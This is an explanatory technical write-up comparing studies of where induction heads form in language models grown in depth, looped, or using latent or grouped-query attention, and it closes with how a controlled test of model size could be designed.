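How a model gets its depth can determine where its induction heads are. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 36-layer model with one that grew from four layers to 36. Both trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

At each growth step, the researchers copied the middle four layers and inserted the copies next to the originals. An 8-layer model became a 12-layer model like this:

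$$0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7 \;\longrightarrow\; 0,1,2,3,4,5,\,2,3,4,5,\,6,7$$

The numbers on the right show which old layer supplied the weights for each new layer. A copy starts out identical to its original, and then the two train separately.

Following this rule from the original four layers shows why heads recur at multiples of four. The first growth step turns layers 0, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3. The next step adds another 0, 1, 2, 3, and the same order continues up to 36 layers. Layer $l$ of the final model therefore descends from original layer

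$$l \bmod 4$$

which is the remainder after dividing $l$ by 4. Every head in original layer 2 has a version in layers 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 34, nine in all.

Two such heads, L2H9 and L2H10, already had high induction scores before the first growth step, which came after about 6.5 billion tokens. Of the 12 strongest induction heads in the final model, 10 come from these two, seven from L2H9 and three from L2H10. The other two descend from heads that scored low at first and developed later. The original L2H10 still has a high score, but three of its copies overtook it.

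The ordinary model, with the same size and training data, had no such repetition. In the starting model, layer 2 has a relative depth of 0.67. In the final model, versions of its heads sit at relative depths from 0.06 to 0.97, though not all of them remain strong. A survey that mixed grown and ordinary models could therefore find a spread in head placement that is unrelated to size.

Copying also preserves the order that induction requires, with the previous-token head in an earlier layer than the induction head. The previous-token head that fed L2H9 must have been in layer 0 or 1, so every copied block contains versions of both heads in that order. The induction heads in higher blocks may use the previous-token head in their own block, the original, or any copy in between.

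Kapl and colleagues also trained a looped model, which runs ten layers, then a block of eight layers twice, then another ten. It performs 36 layer steps with 28 sets of weights. A strong induction head in the repeated block appears twice, eight steps apart, or 0.23 in relative depth. How spread out the heads appear depends on whether a survey counts this as one head or two.

The grown and looped models both rely on their induction heads. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the top-ranked induction heads, these models lost more of their few-shot accuracy, and more of their advantage on late tokens, than the ordinary model did. They trained each type of model only once at this size. The intervals of four and eight follow from how the models were built, but another run might have different ancestors or keep different copies strong.

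### Heads that share keys and values

Some architectures save memory by making heads share information. In multi-head latent attention, each layer compresses a token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, and each head computes its own keys and values from that list. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) studied a 114-million-parameter model of this kind with 24 layers and eight heads per layer.

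All five of the model's induction heads are in layer 12, at a relative depth of 0.52. If five heads were chosen at random from the model's 192, the probability that they would all share a layer would be less than one in a million. S and colleagues place the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, at relative depths of 0.04 to 0.22, but one of their top three is in layer 10, with a score of 0.95.

The researchers suggest that having induction heads in the same layer is efficient because they can share a compressed list. But each layer has its own list, so a second layer could also have induction heads. Induction heads can also all form in one layer with ordinary attention, as they did in the last layer of Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models.

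The five heads are weak by the usual standard, with induction scores of 0.19 to 0.25, below the cut-off of 0.3 that some studies use. S and colleagues measured the scores on children's stories rather than repeated random tokens, so they aren't exactly comparable with that cut-off. They also trained one model once, fine-tuned it on TinyStories before measuring the heads, and did not compare it with an ordinary model of the same size and training. The result shows that this arrangement is possible, but not that latent attention causes it.

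In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, but each has its own queries. In *Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026), Venkatesh compared three Qwen2.5 models, which use this design, with three Pythia models, which don't. Venkatesh had to ablate 22 and 28 heads in the two larger Pythia models to cause 80% damage on the induction test, but only 2 to 6 in the Qwen2.5 models. Depth doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B both have 24 layers.

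These counts give the number of heads involved, not the number of layers they occupy. Pythia 1.4B has 16 heads per layer, so its 22 counted heads could fit in two layers. Pythia 6.9B has 32 per layer, so its 28 could all be in one. The six in Qwen2.5-1.5B could be in six different layers.

The attention maps are more useful than the ablation counts for comparing layers, and they suggest that induction heads are more spread out in the two larger Pythia models than in Qwen2.5-1.5B. High induction scores are scattered across the layers of both Pythia models, while those in Qwen2.5-1.5B cluster around layers 14 to 20 of 28, at relative depths of 0.52 to 0.74.

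The counts may not measure the same thing in the two families. Venkatesh explains that removing one shared set of keys and values affects every head that uses it. Seven heads share each set in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.5-7B, and six do in 2.5-1.5B. If every removal hit a different set, 2 removals would affect 14 heads in the 0.5B model, and 6 would affect 36 in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B model. The last two figures are higher than either Pythia count. If several removals hit the same set, the true numbers are lower. A fair comparison would remove the output of one head at a time in both families.

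Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Any of these could affect how many heads a model uses. Isolating the effect of attention would require two models that differ only in whether heads share keys and values.

### Does Pythia 160M have an induction circuit?

Venkatesh reports that Pythia 160M has no functional induction heads, and that removing up to 20 heads caused no meaningful damage. But when Xu removed just two, L5H0 and L8H2, the model's accuracy on an induction test fell from 4.7% to 0.05%. Both researchers used sequences of random tokens in which A and B appeared once and A appeared again at the end.

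Xu measured success by how often B was the model's top prediction, while Venkatesh subtracted the model's average loss on B from the loss expected from random guessing. Pythia 160M scored −7.7 on Venkatesh's measure, which means it did much worse than chance.

Both results can be true of the same model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of about 10.8, so Pythia 160M's loss was about 18.5. If the model predicted B well in 4.7% of the sequences, with a loss of 1, and gave B almost no probability in the rest, with a loss of 19.4, its average loss would still be 18.5. The few successes barely affect that average, but Xu's accuracy counts only the successes.

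A damage test based on loss also can't detect much when induction heads are removed from this model, because the intact model does no better than chance.

The accuracy of 4.7% is low, but well above the roughly 0.4% that a model would get by copying a random token from the 256-token sequence. Venkatesh's own attention map has one dominant induction score in layer 8, which contains one of the heads that Xu removed. This evidence suggests that Pythia 160M has induction heads, but they are too weak to make it reliable on random tokens.

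### What a controlled test of size would hold constant

A test of depth would train models with different numbers of layers but the same width, number of heads per layer and type of attention. A second series would vary the width but not the number of layers. All the models would train at full depth from the start, on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and optimizer. They would train on the same number of tokens, well beyond the point where induction heads form. Giving larger models more text in proportion to their size, as Sabry and Belz did, would mix the effect of size with that of longer training.

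Some settings can't stay exactly the same. The best learning rate may change with depth, and some training methods start deeper models with smaller weights. The researchers would have to fix the rule for choosing these settings and check that reasonable alternatives didn't change the result.

Each size would also need several runs. Suppose half the runs of a six-layer model put a head in one layer and half in the next. The standard deviation in relative depth would be 0.10. If it were the same at other depths, the number of runs needed at each size would be roughly

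$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.10}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in average relative depth between two sizes. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 0.07, like the range among Xu's three Pythia heads, would take about 32 runs per size. But if a head in layer 5 of a 12-layer model stayed in layer 5 of a 48-layer model, its relative depth would fall by 0.35, and three or four runs of each would be enough. A wide range of depths therefore helps more than many runs of similar models.

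The repeated Pythia runs that Trott used already meet many of these conditions. They include models with 6, 12 and 24 layers trained on the same data, and nine runs of each would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.13 in relative depth. If the heads stayed at layer 5, their relative depth would fall by 0.24 between 12 and 24 layers. Width increases with depth in these models, but the 14- and 70-million-parameter versions both have six layers and differ in width, which allows a partial check on the effect of width. Without training a new model, researchers could score the induction heads in every run and trace which previous-token heads feed them.
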